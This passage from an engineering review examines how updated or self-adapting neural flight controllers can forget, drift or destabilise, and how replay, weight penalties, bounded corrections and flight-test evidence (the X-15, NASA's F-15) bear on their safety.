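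Lippi concludes that networks need to keep adapting after deployment, but the experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because Lippi trained the frozen network on small movements and tested it on large ones. Engineers who retrain on the ground can include large movements in simulation, if their simulator models the stiffness correctly. They can also fly the candidate network in simulation and train again on the states it reaches.

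The training method also affects how a controller behaves. *Comparing Behavioural Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Guidance and Control Networks* (Holt, Origer and Izzo, 2025) compared networks that copied optimal trajectories (behavioural cloning) with networks that learned by trial and error in simulation (reinforcement learning). The cloned networks reproduced the expert closely, but gaps in the examples could limit them. The reinforcement-learning networks adapted better to random disturbances and sometimes found better solutions than the expert's examples, but they depend on the simulator and the reward instead of on examples.

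### Replaying old cases

The most direct protection against forgetting is to keep training on old cases alongside new ones. Engineers can store whole flights with their rewards, or only observations paired with the incumbent's commands. With stored pairs, the training loss penalises departures from the incumbent's command at each stored observation. Wołczyk and colleagues used such pairs for the stages their robot arm had already mastered, and the arm then completed all four stages in 80 per cent of attempts, the best result among the methods they compared.

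The penalty's effect depends on the observations at which it is applied. Wołczyk and colleagues also tried applying it at the observations the new policy encountered during training. On the robot task this failed completely, because the penalty held the network to its old commands in the two stages it still had to learn and did not protect the mastered stages until the arm reached them.

Protection also ends as the old cases run out. In Nolle and colleagues' work, soft actor-critic trained from a store of the last million steps and continued to succeed at perpendicular parking well into the second half of the run. Its success began to decline at around 1.25 million steps, when about a quarter of the store still came from that task. PPO normally discards old flights because a different policy produced them. Stored pairs of observations and commands avoid this problem, and Wołczyk and colleagues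 also used them with PPO.

Results vary even when retraining includes old data. In one sequence of robot tasks in *ACCRUE* (2026), plain replay had a final forgetting score of 0.53, compared with 0.04 for the paper's method. Reducing the share of old demonstrations from 100 per cent to 5 per cent made the results worse.

For competitive tasks, the old cases can be earlier opponents. *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2025) trained each pursuing or evading drone against a frozen collection of them. The resulting controllers kept more of their skill against old strategies than controllers trained against a single opponent. The paper's 42 real flights tested transfer to hardware, not forgetting.

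Replay is probably the best default for a flight controller because observations are short lists of numbers that take up little storage. The main difficulty is rare cases. If strong wind makes up 1 per cent of the stored cases, about 8 per cent of random batches of 256 will contain none, so engineers should oversample such cases. They should also remove cases where the incumbent's command is now wrong, for example because a limit has been tightened, or replay will preserve behaviour that the update was meant to correct.

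### Penalties on important weights

If the old data are no longer available at retraining time, engineers can restrict the weights instead. Elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty to the new training loss:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the incumbent's value of weight i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ, the weight's Fisher information, measures how strongly the policy's commands depend on that weight, averaged over the old data. Engineers calculate F once and store it with the incumbent's weights.

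For a command with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, Fᵢ is the average of (∂u/∂θᵢ)², divided by σ². For example, the two-neuron network might have σ = 1°/s² and old data in which the vehicle is at rest, half the time at +4° and half at −4°. F is then 8 for the first neuron's weight on e, so raising that weight from 2 to 2.5 adds λ to the penalty. If only 1 per cent of the old cases had a positive error, the same change would add 0.02λ. The penalty therefore does little to preserve behaviour in rare situations, which may include the emergencies that matter most.

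It can also penalise harmless changes. Doubling the first neuron's two input weights and halving its output weight leaves every command unchanged but adds a penalty of 20λ.

Elastic weight consolidation has shown a modest benefit in experiments. Nolle and colleagues tried five settings with PPO, and the best reduced the average loss on earlier tasks from 90 to 76 percentage points. A stronger penalty also made training on one task less helpful for the next. Wołczyk and colleagues found that elastic weight consolidation generally did better than plain fine-tuning but worse than the other methods that suited the task. It needs little computation and no old recordings, but where recordings exist, replay is the better choice.

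### Freezing weights

Freezing some weights limits what training can change, sometimes too much. If an engineer freezes the first layer of the two-neuron network and trains only the output weights, training can strengthen or weaken the network's commands on each side. But the ratio between its responses to error and turn rate stays at 2 to 3, so training cannot provide more damping for the same stiffness, even if the vehicle needs it.

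Evidence on whether freezing weights prevents forgetting is mixed. *RIFAR* (2026) warns that low-rank adaptation, which trains a small addition to frozen weights, does not guarantee retention just because it trains fewer numbers. But Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, found almost no forgetting when they used low-rank adaptation to train large robot models on several tasks in turn. On one set of tasks, average success rose from 57 to 81 per cent, and success on earlier tasks fell by only 0.3 percentage points. When they added elastic weight consolidation, the average reached only 66 per cent.

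Hu and colleagues attribute this to a combination of low-rank adaptation, a large pretrained model, and reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. Removing any one of them markedly increased forgetting. Their models have billions of weights and were pretrained on large robot datasets. A flight controller with a few thousand weights has had no such pretraining, so engineers should not count on the same result.

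They also tested a method that gives each new task its own additional weights and leaves the existing ones unchanged, which prevents forgetting by design. Average success on the same set of tasks was 80 per cent. A drone could carry one set of weights for normal flight and another for a damaged propeller, but the difficulty is choosing the right set. Hu and colleagues' models are given the task as a written instruction, whereas a drone has to detect the damage from its sensor readings. A wrong choice or a badly timed switch could itself cause a loss of control.

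### A bounded correction to the incumbent's command

The incumbent can also stay in the loop, with a trained correction added to its command:

u = u_incumbent + g, with |g| ≤ c

Software cuts the correction off at c, whatever the new weights are. For the scalar loop with a = 1, the table gives what is guaranteed even if the correction always pushes in the worst direction:

| Limit c | Recovery guaranteed from | Final distance at most |
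|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.79 |

If c exceeds about 0.61, the worst correction can drive the vehicle away from any starting point. These figures hold for any set of weights in the correction network, so engineers need to calculate them only once. None of the methods above has this advantage. Setting c to zero restores the incumbent exactly.

Lippi's frozen network also corrected a retained controller, but its corrections had no such limit. Keeping that controller in the loop was not enough to prevent divergence in those 64 runs.

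However, a small correction can only make small improvements. If a damaged propeller produces half its former thrust, the vehicle may need commands twice as large, so the correction would have to be as large as the incumbent's own command. The guarantee also requires a model of the incumbent's closed loop that is good enough to find the edge of its region of attraction. This takes one line of algebra for the scalar loop but may be impractical for a drone with a dozen state variables. A bounded correction is therefore better suited to fine adjustments than to compensating for a substantial change in the vehicle.

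### Policy distance and forgetting

Instead of restricting the weights, engineers can restrict the policy. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to each command. If both policies add normally distributed noise with the same standard deviation σ, and their average commands differ by Δu, it is

KL = (Δu)² / (2σ²)

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested how well different measures of change predict forgetting. They trained a small network on two sets of images, fine-tuned it on one set in various ways, and measured the loss of accuracy on the other. The KL divergence from the original network explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. The size of the weight change explained 34 to 58 per cent, depending on how they measured it. Weighting the changes by Fisher information, as elastic weight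 consolidation does, gave 58 per cent.

KL divergence was less closely related to forgetting in language models, where it explained 71 per cent of the variation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 in its language-model tests, which means divergence explained about a quarter of the variation. In some cases, a larger divergence did not bring more forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues also fine-tuned a robot model to pick up a can and checked whether it could still open and close drawers. Reinforcement learning preserved the old skill better than copying examples did. They attribute this to reinforcement learning reweighting actions the model already tends to take, whereas copying examples can move it towards any behaviour.

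They measured the divergence on the new task because nobody can list everything a large general model could do before retraining. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that limiting this divergence prevents forgetting only if the new data resemble the old. In the two-neuron network, for example, if the new data contain only a vehicle at rest with negative errors, raising the first neuron's weight on e from 2 to 2.5 leaves every command in those data unchanged. The KL divergence is therefore zero, but the command at +4° has changed from −8 to −10.

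*RL Forgets!* also derives an upper bound on the return lost on an old task from the divergence measured on old-task data. A flight controller has a stated operating domain, so its developers can collect observations from every part of that domain and measure the divergence on them. This works much like replaying stored observations and requires the same data.

### What the trust-region bound guarantees

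Schulman and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved a guarantee based on policy distance. The return is the sum of rewards over a flight, discounted by a factor γ per step. Its average under the updated policy is at least

predicted return − 4εγ/(1−γ)² · KL_max

The prediction assumes that the vehicle visits the same states as under the incumbent. The penalty accounts for the other states it will visit, so it covers the kind of shift that Lippi calls the action error. KL_max is the largest divergence at any state, and ε is the most that a single command can raise or lower the expected return compared with following the incumbent.

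At γ = 0.95, the factor is 4 · 0.95/0.05² = 1,520, multiplied by ε. If rewards are at most 1, the return cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. With ε = 1, the penalties are:

| KL_max | Change in average command | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2.5σ | 4,750 |
| 0.2 | 0.63σ | 304 |
| 0.013 | 0.16σ | 20 |
| 0.00066 | 0.036σ | 1 |

If no reward is negative, the guarantee is useless at a divergence of 0.2, because the return can't fall below zero and the guaranteed minimum is about −284. The penalty stays within 1 only if the command changes by no more than 0.036σ in any state. If σ is 1°/s², this limit is about a seventieth of the largest change caused by altering one weight in the two-neuron network.

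A smaller ε would tighten the bound. At ε = 0.01, the penalty for a divergence of 0.2 is only 3. But near a safety limit, a single bad command can lose all the reward from the rest of the flight, so ε could be close to 20. Longer horizons make the bound much weaker. At γ = 0.995, a common setting, the factor is 159,200, while the largest return is only 200.

Flying cannot measure KL_max, the largest divergence over all states, because no flight visits every state. Practical methods therefore cap the average divergence over sampled states. If the average over 1,000 states is 0.01, the divergence at one of them can still be 10, which is a change in command of 4.5σ. PPO limits the change at each training step relative to the latest policy, not the incumbent, so a hundred steps of 0.036σ in the same direction add up to 3.6σ. This kind of limit did not prevent the loss of 90 percentage points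 in the parking experiment.

The KL divergence also depends on σ, which is largely a training choice. Many controllers fly without added noise, and as σ approaches zero, any fixed difference in command makes the divergence grow without limit. A cap on the divergence is therefore hard to interpret unless the engineers also state σ.

Even a tight bound would apply only to the average return. If one flight in 1,000 loses all its reward because the vehicle breaks a limit, the average return falls by at most 0.02 out of 20. A cap on distance is a sensible way to make large changes less likely during training, but it does not prove that the updated vehicle will stay within its limits.

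### Editing weights with language models

Direct editing avoids training, but until recently was practical only for simple changes such as rescaling a layer. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, Oksanen (2026) let two large language models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, rewrite the weights of a network that steers a tractor. The network has 253 weights, fewer than most flight controllers but more than Kessler and colleagues' network for a gliding drone.

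The starting network was trained with PPO for a tractor whose steering responded with a 0.2-second delay followed by a 0.2-second lag. The steering oscillated on the new tractor, which had a 0.45-second delay and a 0.75-second lag. The language models received the weights as text, the tractor's equations and a recorded run, but could not execute code. Each model could submit 25 proposals, and after each one Oksanen returned the results of a simulation on 64 paths.

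Astra altered 144 weights, mostly by multiplying groups of them, and set 32 of these to zero. Fable set 227 weights to zero and gave new values to the rest, so it effectively replaced the controller. Oksanen then tested the results on 512 unseen simulated paths. The score is the average sideways error in centimetres plus 200 times the share of failed paths:

| Controller | Simulation used | Failed paths | Score |
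|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | none | 352 | 190.5 |
| Edited by Astra | 25 proposals | 0 | 7.8 |
| Edited by Fable | 25 proposals | 1 | 9.4 |
| Random search, five runs | 25 proposals each | 1 to 28 | 15.4 (median) |
| Starting network retrained with PPO | 20 million steps | 0 | 2.8 |
| Conventional path-following formula | tuned in simulation | 0 | 7.0 |

Simulated feedback was essential. In a separate test without it, all ten of Fable's independent attempts correctly named the delayed steering response as the cause of the oscillation, but only two of the edits removed all failures, and three made the controller worse. A convincing explanation of an edit is therefore no evidence that the edit works. Calculating the damping of the closed loop for small deviations was much more informative, as it ranked the ten attempts almost exactly by number of failures. However, Fable's final repair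 was stable by this calculation and still failed on one path.

Oksanen also drove the real tractor along a 2.8 km path across a sloping field, with an operator in the cab. Eight controllers took turns: the two edited networks, two that the language models had written from all-zero weights, three trained with PPO, and the conventional formula. None needed intervention. The typical error, averaged over two lanes per controller, ranged from 12.6 to 27.8 cm, with 18.5 cm for the conventional formula and 19.8 cm for Fable's repair.

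The main benefit for an assessor is that some of the results are readable. Fable's repair has only 25 non-zero weights, arranged like a classical controller with an inner and an outer loop, and most of the gains Fable stated matched those Oksanen measured. Astra's version is as hard to read as the original. When Oksanen asked Astra how each weight affected stability and tracking, it declined to answer for 252 of the 253 weights, saying that the closed-loop effect of a single weight cannot be judged locally.

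The evidence is still thin. Oksanen ran only one repair session per model, at one speed, and used those same sessions to develop the prompt. Oksanen also cites work in which Astra read a network of 353 weights reliably but made more errors with one of 3,457, and many flight controllers are larger than that. The edited networks' test scores all come from the new tractor, so it is unknown whether these networks can still steer the tractor the original network was trained for.

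## Controllers that keep learning in flight

Unlike retraining on the ground, on-board adaptation produces new weights during the flight. Before take-off, engineers can examine only the starting weights, the rule that will update them, and any limits on how much they may change.

### From tracking error to a new weight

Many adaptive flight controllers run a small reference model that calculates how the vehicle should respond to the pilot's or autopilot's command. The difference between the vehicle's actual response and the model's is the tracking error, written e in this section. A formula called the update law turns this error into weight changes.

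One weight is enough to show how it works. Suppose the vehicle that turns about a single axis has to hold a turn rate r, and damage adds a constant angular acceleration p that nobody has measured. The controller has one adaptive weight, w, which it subtracts from its command:

dω/dt = u + p, with u = −2(ω − r) − w

The reference model follows the same equation without the damage, dω_m/dt = −2(ω_m − r). With e = ω − ω_m, the error obeys

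de/dt = −2e + (p − w)

and the update law is

dw/dt = γe

Here γ is the adaptation rate. If the vehicle turns faster than the model, e is positive, so w rises and the command falls. The weight stops changing only when w equals p and the damage no longer affects the turn rate. In a larger network, each adaptive weight multiplies an input φ, and its update law is dw/dt = γeφ, so a weight changes only while its input is nonzero.

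Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues note in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* that almost all learning algorithms in adaptive control calculate a new value by adding a learning gain times an error to the old value. They also point out that such software is deterministic, so the same starting weights and inputs always produce the same result. In their view, the difficulty is showing that learning converges, does so quickly enough, and remains stable in the process.

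### What the Lyapunov argument proves

The usual proof follows a method of the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov: find a quantity that behaves like energy and show that it can't increase. For the one-weight controller, it is

V = e²/2 + (w − p)²/(2γ)

Differentiating V and inserting the two equations for e and w gives

dV/dt = −2e² + e(p − w) + e(w − p) = −2e²

Engineers choose the update law so that the last two terms cancel whatever the value of p. Since V never increases, neither the tracking error nor the weight error can exceed a limit set by the initial value of V. A further step in the proof shows that e tends to zero. If e and w both start at zero, e never exceeds p/√γ.

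The result covers damage of any size, but it assumes that the damage is constant, that the command takes effect immediately, and that the equation of motion has the right form. It also assumes that the adaptive weights enter the command linearly, as w does here. This is true only of the weights in a network's last layer, so the argument does not cover systems like those of Pan and colleagues or Ren and colleagues, which retrain earlier layers in flight.

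Real disturbances vary, and with an extra disturbance of up to D, one can show only that dV/dt ≤ −2e² + D|e|. V is then certain to fall only while the size of the error exceeds D/2. Below that, the weight can drift, and the proof requires an additional mechanism to limit it. With such a mechanism, the error ends up within some bound, but according to Jacklin and colleagues, the theory gives no way to calculate that bound or the time needed to reach it. Even the simple limit p/√γ depends on p, the damage, which nobody has measured.

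The proof also gives little information about how the vehicle moves before the error settles. The table compares two adaptation rates for p = 2°/s². The last column is the delay between command and response at which the loop becomes unstable.

| Adaptation rate γ | Limit on error | Actual peak error | Overshoot of the weight | Delay that causes instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0°/s | 0.55°/s | 16% | 0.36 s |
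| 100 | 0.2°/s | 0.17°/s | 73% | 0.02 s |

The faster rate makes the command swing at about 10 radians per second, and a delay of 0.02 seconds, which a filter and an actuator can easily add, is enough to destabilise the loop. Someone who judged by the proof alone would miss these problems and prefer the faster rate.

A small tracking error does not show that the weights are correct. Suppose the effect of the damage is a weighted sum of two inputs, with true weights of 2 and 1, and both inputs stay at 1 for a while. The total effect is 3. Starting from zero, the update law raises both weights equally and stops at 1.5 and 1.5, with no tracking error left. If the second input then changes to −1, the true effect is 2 − 1 = 1, but the network's correction is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, and the error returns during the manoeuvre.

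### Unmodelled dynamics and the X-15

In the early 1980s, Charles Rohrs and colleagues at MIT published a counterexample that changed how engineers regarded these proofs. They designed their controller for a plant with the transfer function 2/(s + 1), which stays stable under any positive feedback gain. The simulated plant also contained a fast, well-damped component, 229/(s² + 30s + 229), of a kind that designers usually leave out. With this component, the loop becomes unstable when the gain exceeds about 17, and at that threshold it oscillates at 16.1 radians per second.

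The update law did not account for that limit. Rohrs and colleagues showed that a sinusoidal command at an unfavourable frequency, or a small persistent disturbance in the measured output, could raise the adaptive gain until the loop became unstable. The proof was correct, but it relied on an assumption that the plant violated.

Self-adjusting flight controllers had already flown by then. *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) traces their first tests to the X-15, a rocket plane of the 1960s. One of the three X-15s had a controller that used no neural network; it raised its gains until it detected a slight oscillation, then lowered them.

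On 15 November 1967, this aircraft broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. It had drifted off its heading and entered a spin at high altitude. After Adams recovered from the spin, the adaptive controller went into a sustained oscillation and failed to lower its gains as the air became denser. The pitching motion grew until the structure failed. The controller did not start the accident, but the accident is evidence that an adaptive controller can obstruct a recovery.

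### Drift and bursting

Weights can also move towards instability while the vehicle appears to be flying well. The scalar plant shows this if a steady wind adds 0.1 per step:

xₖ₊₁ = 1.2xₖ + uₖ + 0.1, with uₖ = −wₖxₖ

The right weight is 1.2, which removes any deviation in one step except for the wind's 0.1. The loop is stable for weights between 0.2 and 2.2. After each step, the controller updates the weight:

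wₖ₊₁ = wₖ + 0.5 · xₖxₖ₊₁ / (1 + xₖ²)

The rule raises the weight if the vehicle is still on the same side of the target after the command, since this suggests the command was too weak. It lowers the weight if the vehicle has crossed to the other side. But the wind always leaves the vehicle on the same side, so the weight keeps rising even if it starts at exactly 1.2.

It takes about 470 steps to reach 2.2, or a little over nine seconds at 50 commands a second. Meanwhile, the deviation shrinks from 0.10 to 0.05, so anyone watching only the tracking error would conclude that the controller was improving. In calm conditions, the weight can even pass 2.2 unnoticed, because there is no oscillation to grow yet. Suppose it has reached 2.3 when a gust moves the vehicle to 0.5:

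| Steps after the gust | Deviation x | Weight w |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.30 |
| 1 | −0.45 | 2.21 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 2.11 |
| 3 | −0.40 | 2.02 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 1.95 |
| 5 | −0.22 | 1.91 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 1.86 |

A weight of 1.2 would have reduced the deviation to 0.1 after one step. Instead, the vehicle swings from side to side, and these swings finally provide the information the update law needs to lower the weight. The oscillation dies out, the wind again dominates the motion, and the weight starts rising again. Engineers call the slow movement parameter drift and the sudden oscillations bursting. A burst can end before anyone has diagnosed it. This one ended only because the vehicle could recover from swings of that size, and a vehicle with a narrow region of attraction might not have recovered.

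Jacklin and colleagues describe a related problem in controllers that estimate a model of the vehicle. Once control is good, the commands hardly change, but the sensors still produce noise. The controller then fits its model to the noise, and the estimated effect of the commands tends towards zero.

### Remedies for drift

A dead zone stops learning while the error is small. If the scalar controller ignores deviations below 0.12, a wind of 0.1 no longer moves the weight. A wind of 0.15 still moves it, but only to 1.45, where the deviation falls below the threshold. However, the controller also ignores any damage whose effect stays below 0.12.

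Leakage pulls the weight back towards a trusted value. Subtracting 0.01 · (w − 1.2) at every step makes the weight settle at about 1.5 in the original wind. But it also erases useful learning. During calm flight, half of any correction disappears in 69 steps, and the controller has to relearn it when the next disturbance comes. A common variant makes the leakage proportional to the size of the error, so the weights stay put while the vehicle is tracking well.

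Projection stops the weight at the edge of a permitted range. If w stays between 0.7 and 1.7, every deviation caused by a gust at least halves at each step, whatever the update law does inside that range. Projection is the easiest of these remedies to assess because engineers can analyse the permitted range before the flight. It is difficult, however, to choose a range that is safe and still wide enough for the damage. For example, if an actuator loses 60 per cent of its force, the best weight is 3.0, but a controller limited to 1.7 removes only about half of a deviation per step.

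Engineers can also reduce the adaptation rate. At a tenth of the rate, the drift still occurs but takes about 4,700 steps instead of 470, which gives a monitor more time to detect it. The loop can also tolerate a longer delay, but recovery from sudden damage is slower.

Another approach is to add a small test signal to the commands so that the data always contain enough information. Jacklin and colleagues call both this and switching off learning from time to time ad hoc fixes, and consider them very difficult to verify analytically.

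### NASA's adaptive F-15

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project, which used the modified F-15, developed two generations of learning controller. The first combined networks trained before flight with an online network. According to a NASA fact sheet, its purpose was to map the aerodynamic changes that failures cause and pass the information to the flight controller. The second generation used tracking errors to change the weights directly, without trying to identify the cause of the errors.

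Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe the second generation. A conventional controller used a simplified model of the aircraft to calculate the surface movements needed for a desired response. Three small networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, added corrections to its commands. Each network was a weighted sum of its inputs, with 23 weights in all, and the update law ran every 0.0125 seconds:

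dW/dt = −G (U_err · B_a + L · |U_err| · W)

Here U_err is the error signal, B_a holds the network's inputs, and G is the adaptation rate. The last term is leakage proportional to the size of the error. The engineers also added dead zones and limited the size of the weights. To set the dead-zone thresholds, they flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator without failures and set each threshold to 120 per cent of the recorded errors.

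In one set of flights, starting in early 2006, the software froze the left stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control. A pitch command then produced only half the expected pitching moment and also caused a strong roll. Flight measurements showed that moving the stick fore and aft produced more roll rate than pitch rate. Two test pilots flew in formation with another aircraft, first without the failure, then with it, and finally with both the failure and adaptation.

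Adaptation generally improved the pitch response, but in roll the pilots encountered a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's motion and make it worse. Burken, Hanson and colleagues later judged in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that the system had given little or no improvement under control-surface failures. Dead zones, leakage and weight limits guard against drift, but they do not ensure that a pilot can fly the aircraft with the adapted controller. The engineers had some warning, since NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2005) had recorded problems with combining this type of controller and an adaptive network when a surface fails.

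Results were better for a loss of stability. The aircraft had two canards, small surfaces ahead of the wing, which moved with the angle of attack to keep it stable in pitch. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports flights in which the software multiplied this movement by a negative number, which destabilised the aircraft. The table gives stability margins measured without adaptation. The middle column, converted from Bosworth's decibel values, shows how far the loop's gain could fall before the aircraft became unstable. The phase margin is the additional lag the loop could tolerate.

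| Canard multiplier (normal = 1) | Tolerable fall in gain | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 46% | 47.3° |
| −1.00 | 30% | 41.3° |
| −1.25 | 25% | 27.6° |
| −1.50 | 18% | 17.4° |
| −1.75 | 7% | 12.4° |

With adaptation, the margins improved and the aircraft followed its reference model more closely. At the time of the report, the pilots had flown with adaptation only up to −1.50. However, the weights kept changing as long as the pilot kept manoeuvring. Bosworth also explains that the system only reduces the tracking error and does not measure stability margins or act to increase them. Learning stops once the error is small enough, whatever margin is left.

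The engineers analysed the flights by freezing the weights at the values recorded at the end of a task and calculating the aircraft's response with standard linear methods. This describes the controller accurately at that moment, but can't show what happens while the weights are changing. A pilot correcting the same error as the network may find the response changing during the correction.

### Confidence intervals for a changing network

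NASA also developed tools to monitor the network as it learned. The Confidence Tool represents the weights with a probability distribution instead of single numbers. It updates this distribution using Bayesian statistics as data arrive, and uses it to calculate a confidence interval around the network's output.

In the example with two weights, suppose each weight starts with a standard deviation of 1, and the network receives 100 measurements with noise of standard deviation 1, always with both inputs at 1. The output for this input then has a standard deviation of only 0.10. If the second input changes to −1, the standard deviation rises to 1.41, because the data have determined the sum of the weights but not their difference. Such an interval can reveal this uncertainty, which could not be seen from the small tracking error before the change.

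Gupta, Guenther and colleagues tested the tool in an F-15 simulator by having a canard fail at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75. The interval was narrow before the failure, widened considerably after it, and narrowed again as the pilot's stick movements provided new data. The researchers also developed an envelope tool, which is Bayesian too, and intend to use both tools to estimate the aircraft's handling qualities during flight.

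Jacklin and colleagues suggest using the interval to switch learning on and off. The tool needs only two tuning parameters, which engineers can calculate from the expected noise. However, it can't distinguish the best set of weights from one that is merely better than its neighbours. A narrow interval therefore means the network's output is consistent with recent data, but the aircraft may still handle badly.

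Separate simulations by Gupta and colleagues show that a damaged aircraft can still handle differently for the pilot after the network has fully adapted. They fitted a simple pitch model to the undamaged aircraft and to the damaged one after adaptation. The natural frequency fell from 2.9 to 2.02 radians per second, the damping ratio fell from 1.1 to 0.63, and the effective delay rose from 0.005 to 0.026 seconds. The model also fitted the damaged aircraft less well.

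### Learning a control law from nothing

Whereas the F-15's networks corrected an existing controller, Konatala and colleagues had a controller learn to manage the pitch rate and roll rate of a Cessna Citation II, a small passenger jet, without a prior model of the aircraft. The method uses reinforcement learning but no neural network. It estimates a local linear model of the aircraft 1,000 times a second and uses it to find commands with a low combined penalty for tracking error and control effort. The changing parameters play the same role as a network's weights, so this work is relevant to neural-network controllers.

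The algorithm starts with no data, so each trial began with deliberate control movements. For pitch, the elevator followed a standard pattern of alternating deflections, and the algorithm spent 20 seconds estimating the model before it took control. It still needed such movements after that, because with the published settings a measurement loses half its influence after about 0.17 seconds. In a quiet stretch of flight, the estimate is soon based mostly on noise.

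Between November 2022 and December 2023, the team flew 36 trials and marked seven as failures. Four of these were among the first eight trials. In two of them, the algorithm estimated model parameters with the wrong sign, and in one it also gave inverted commands. A wrong sign is much more dangerous than a poorly tuned gain because it makes every correction increase the error. Two other failures, one in November 2022 and one in August 2023, occurred when the aircraft departed from level flight around the model-learning phase.

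Later trials were more consistent, and the controller kept tracking roll commands while the pilots extended the flaps to 15° and retracted them. The last two failures happened when the pilots moved the flaps on to 40° and back during learning. The criterion for success was fairly lenient, since the team counted some trials with an oscillating response as successes.

The learning controller also needed some conventional engineering. In simulation, its tracking accuracy varied between airspeeds of 85 and 105 m/s until the team adjusted the error penalty according to dynamic pressure, which rises with air density and speed. Konatala and colleagues add that the US Federal Aviation Administration had not yet certified any adaptive flight control system.

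### Restricting what may change

Engineers can analyse more of a controller before flight when it can change fewer quantities in flight. The strictest option is gain scheduling, in which the flight computer selects from gains that engineers calculated for known conditions. Jacklin and colleagues recommend gain scheduling where the conditions are well defined and would reserve learning for changes that nobody can predict.

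Neural-Fly, a quadrotor controller published by O'Connell, Shi and colleagues in 2022, adapts only the final linear layer of its network in flight. Engineers train the earlier layers beforehand, on flights in different winds, to produce a set of functions, and the final layer estimates the aerodynamic force as a weighted sum of them. Because the estimate is linear in the weights being adapted, a Lyapunov argument like the one above can apply. But the controller can represent only forces that are weighted sums of these fixed functions. If damage is unlike anything in the training flights, there may be no weights that fit the resulting forces well.

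RAPTOR, the recurrent network of Eschmann and colleagues, adapts through its memory and keeps its weights fixed. Engineers can therefore test the complete controller before flight, and one flight cannot leave the weights worse for the next. But the memory changes the control law in practice. Two drones with the same weights and current observation can issue different commands if their recent flights differed, so testers have to vary the sequence of events before each test case as well as the case itself. The Lyapunov argument for update laws does not apply because RAPTOR has no explicit update law, and evidence of good adaptation has to come from tests.

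*Real-Time Learning Based Planning for Autonomous Rendezvous in Space*, by Kumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, describes a neural network that guides a simulated spacecraft from 100 m away to a point 5 m from a satellite in geostationary orbit. The approach takes two hours, with a new command every 10 seconds. The network's three outputs are multiplied by a 3 × 3 matrix, and only the nine numbers in this matrix change in flight, while the network's own weights, about 6,900 of them, stay fixed.

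If the spacecraft strays too far from its planned path, the algorithm uses recent flight data to solve two regression problems. The first estimates how the real thrust differs from the commanded thrust, and the second calculates the matrix that best compensates. In the tests, the thrusters produced 70, 60 and 80 per cent of the commanded force along the three axes, so the ideal matrix would multiply the commands by 1.43, 1.67 and 1.25. An engineer can check numbers like these directly.

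| Simulated case | Average final position error |
|---|---|
| No fault | 1.33 m |
| Fault from the start, no adaptation | 24.79 m |
| Fault from the start, with adaptation | 3.05 m |
| Fault after 1,000 s, with adaptation | 4.29 m |

Each average covers 100 simulated flights. Kumar and colleagues also prove that the distance between the network's trajectory and the optimal one stays bounded if the copying error and the disturbance are bounded. The proof resembles the earlier argument for trajectories that converge, but it applies to the network before adaptation and doesn't cover the changes to the matrix. Kumar and colleagues chose the threshold for starting adaptation by experiment, not from the bound. For the fault that appeared after 1,000 seconds, the threshold was 0.25 m.

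The regressions include a penalty against extreme values, similar in purpose to leakage, but its coefficient was 10⁻²⁵, which is practically zero. The penalty may therefore not have been necessary in these simulations. It may well be necessary with noisy navigation data, and tests with realistic noise would be needed to establish whether the nine numbers remain sensible.

### A vision network trained in orbit

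Satellites have already trained neural networks in space, but those networks were not necessarily controllers. In August 2025, Lupu, Grauer and colleagues trained a vision network on a CubeSat, a small standardised satellite, to mark the Moon in thermal images (*Learning in Orbit*, 2026). People on the ground labelled 40 images and sent up the labels, and the satellite's graphics processor trained the network on the labelled images in about 13 minutes. Sending labels instead of a new set of weights reduced the upload from 6.5 MB to 172 KB.

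The satellite then used the network to point itself at the Moon. The network located the Moon in each image, a filter smoothed the position, and a fixed control law converted the offset from the image centre into a command for the attitude control system. Training changed the network but not the control law.

In early attempts, the satellite repeatedly swung past the Moon. Lupu and colleagues found that they had accidentally set the control gain to 2, so an offset of 10 pixels produced a command to turn by 20. Even without delay, the offset would alternate between +10 and −10 indefinitely. A buffer also delayed the images by several frames. If the image is one frame old, a simple calculation shows that a gain of 1 still causes a lasting oscillation, whereas a gain of 0.5 reduces the swings by about 30 per cent per frame.

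The average pointing error over the first three minutes of each run fell from 177 pixels on 10 January 2026 to 7 pixels on 26 January. Between these runs, the team lowered the gain from 1 to 0.5 and switched off a smoothing filter. Both runs used the same network weights, trained in December, so the improvement came from the control settings and not from learning.

The perception model outlined the Moon imprecisely, so the Moon's estimated centre shifted from one image to the next, and the satellite oscillated slightly as it followed these shifts. Updating a perception network can therefore change how a vehicle moves even if the control law stays the same, and testing image accuracy alone would not measure that effect.

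## Testing the updated controller against the old one

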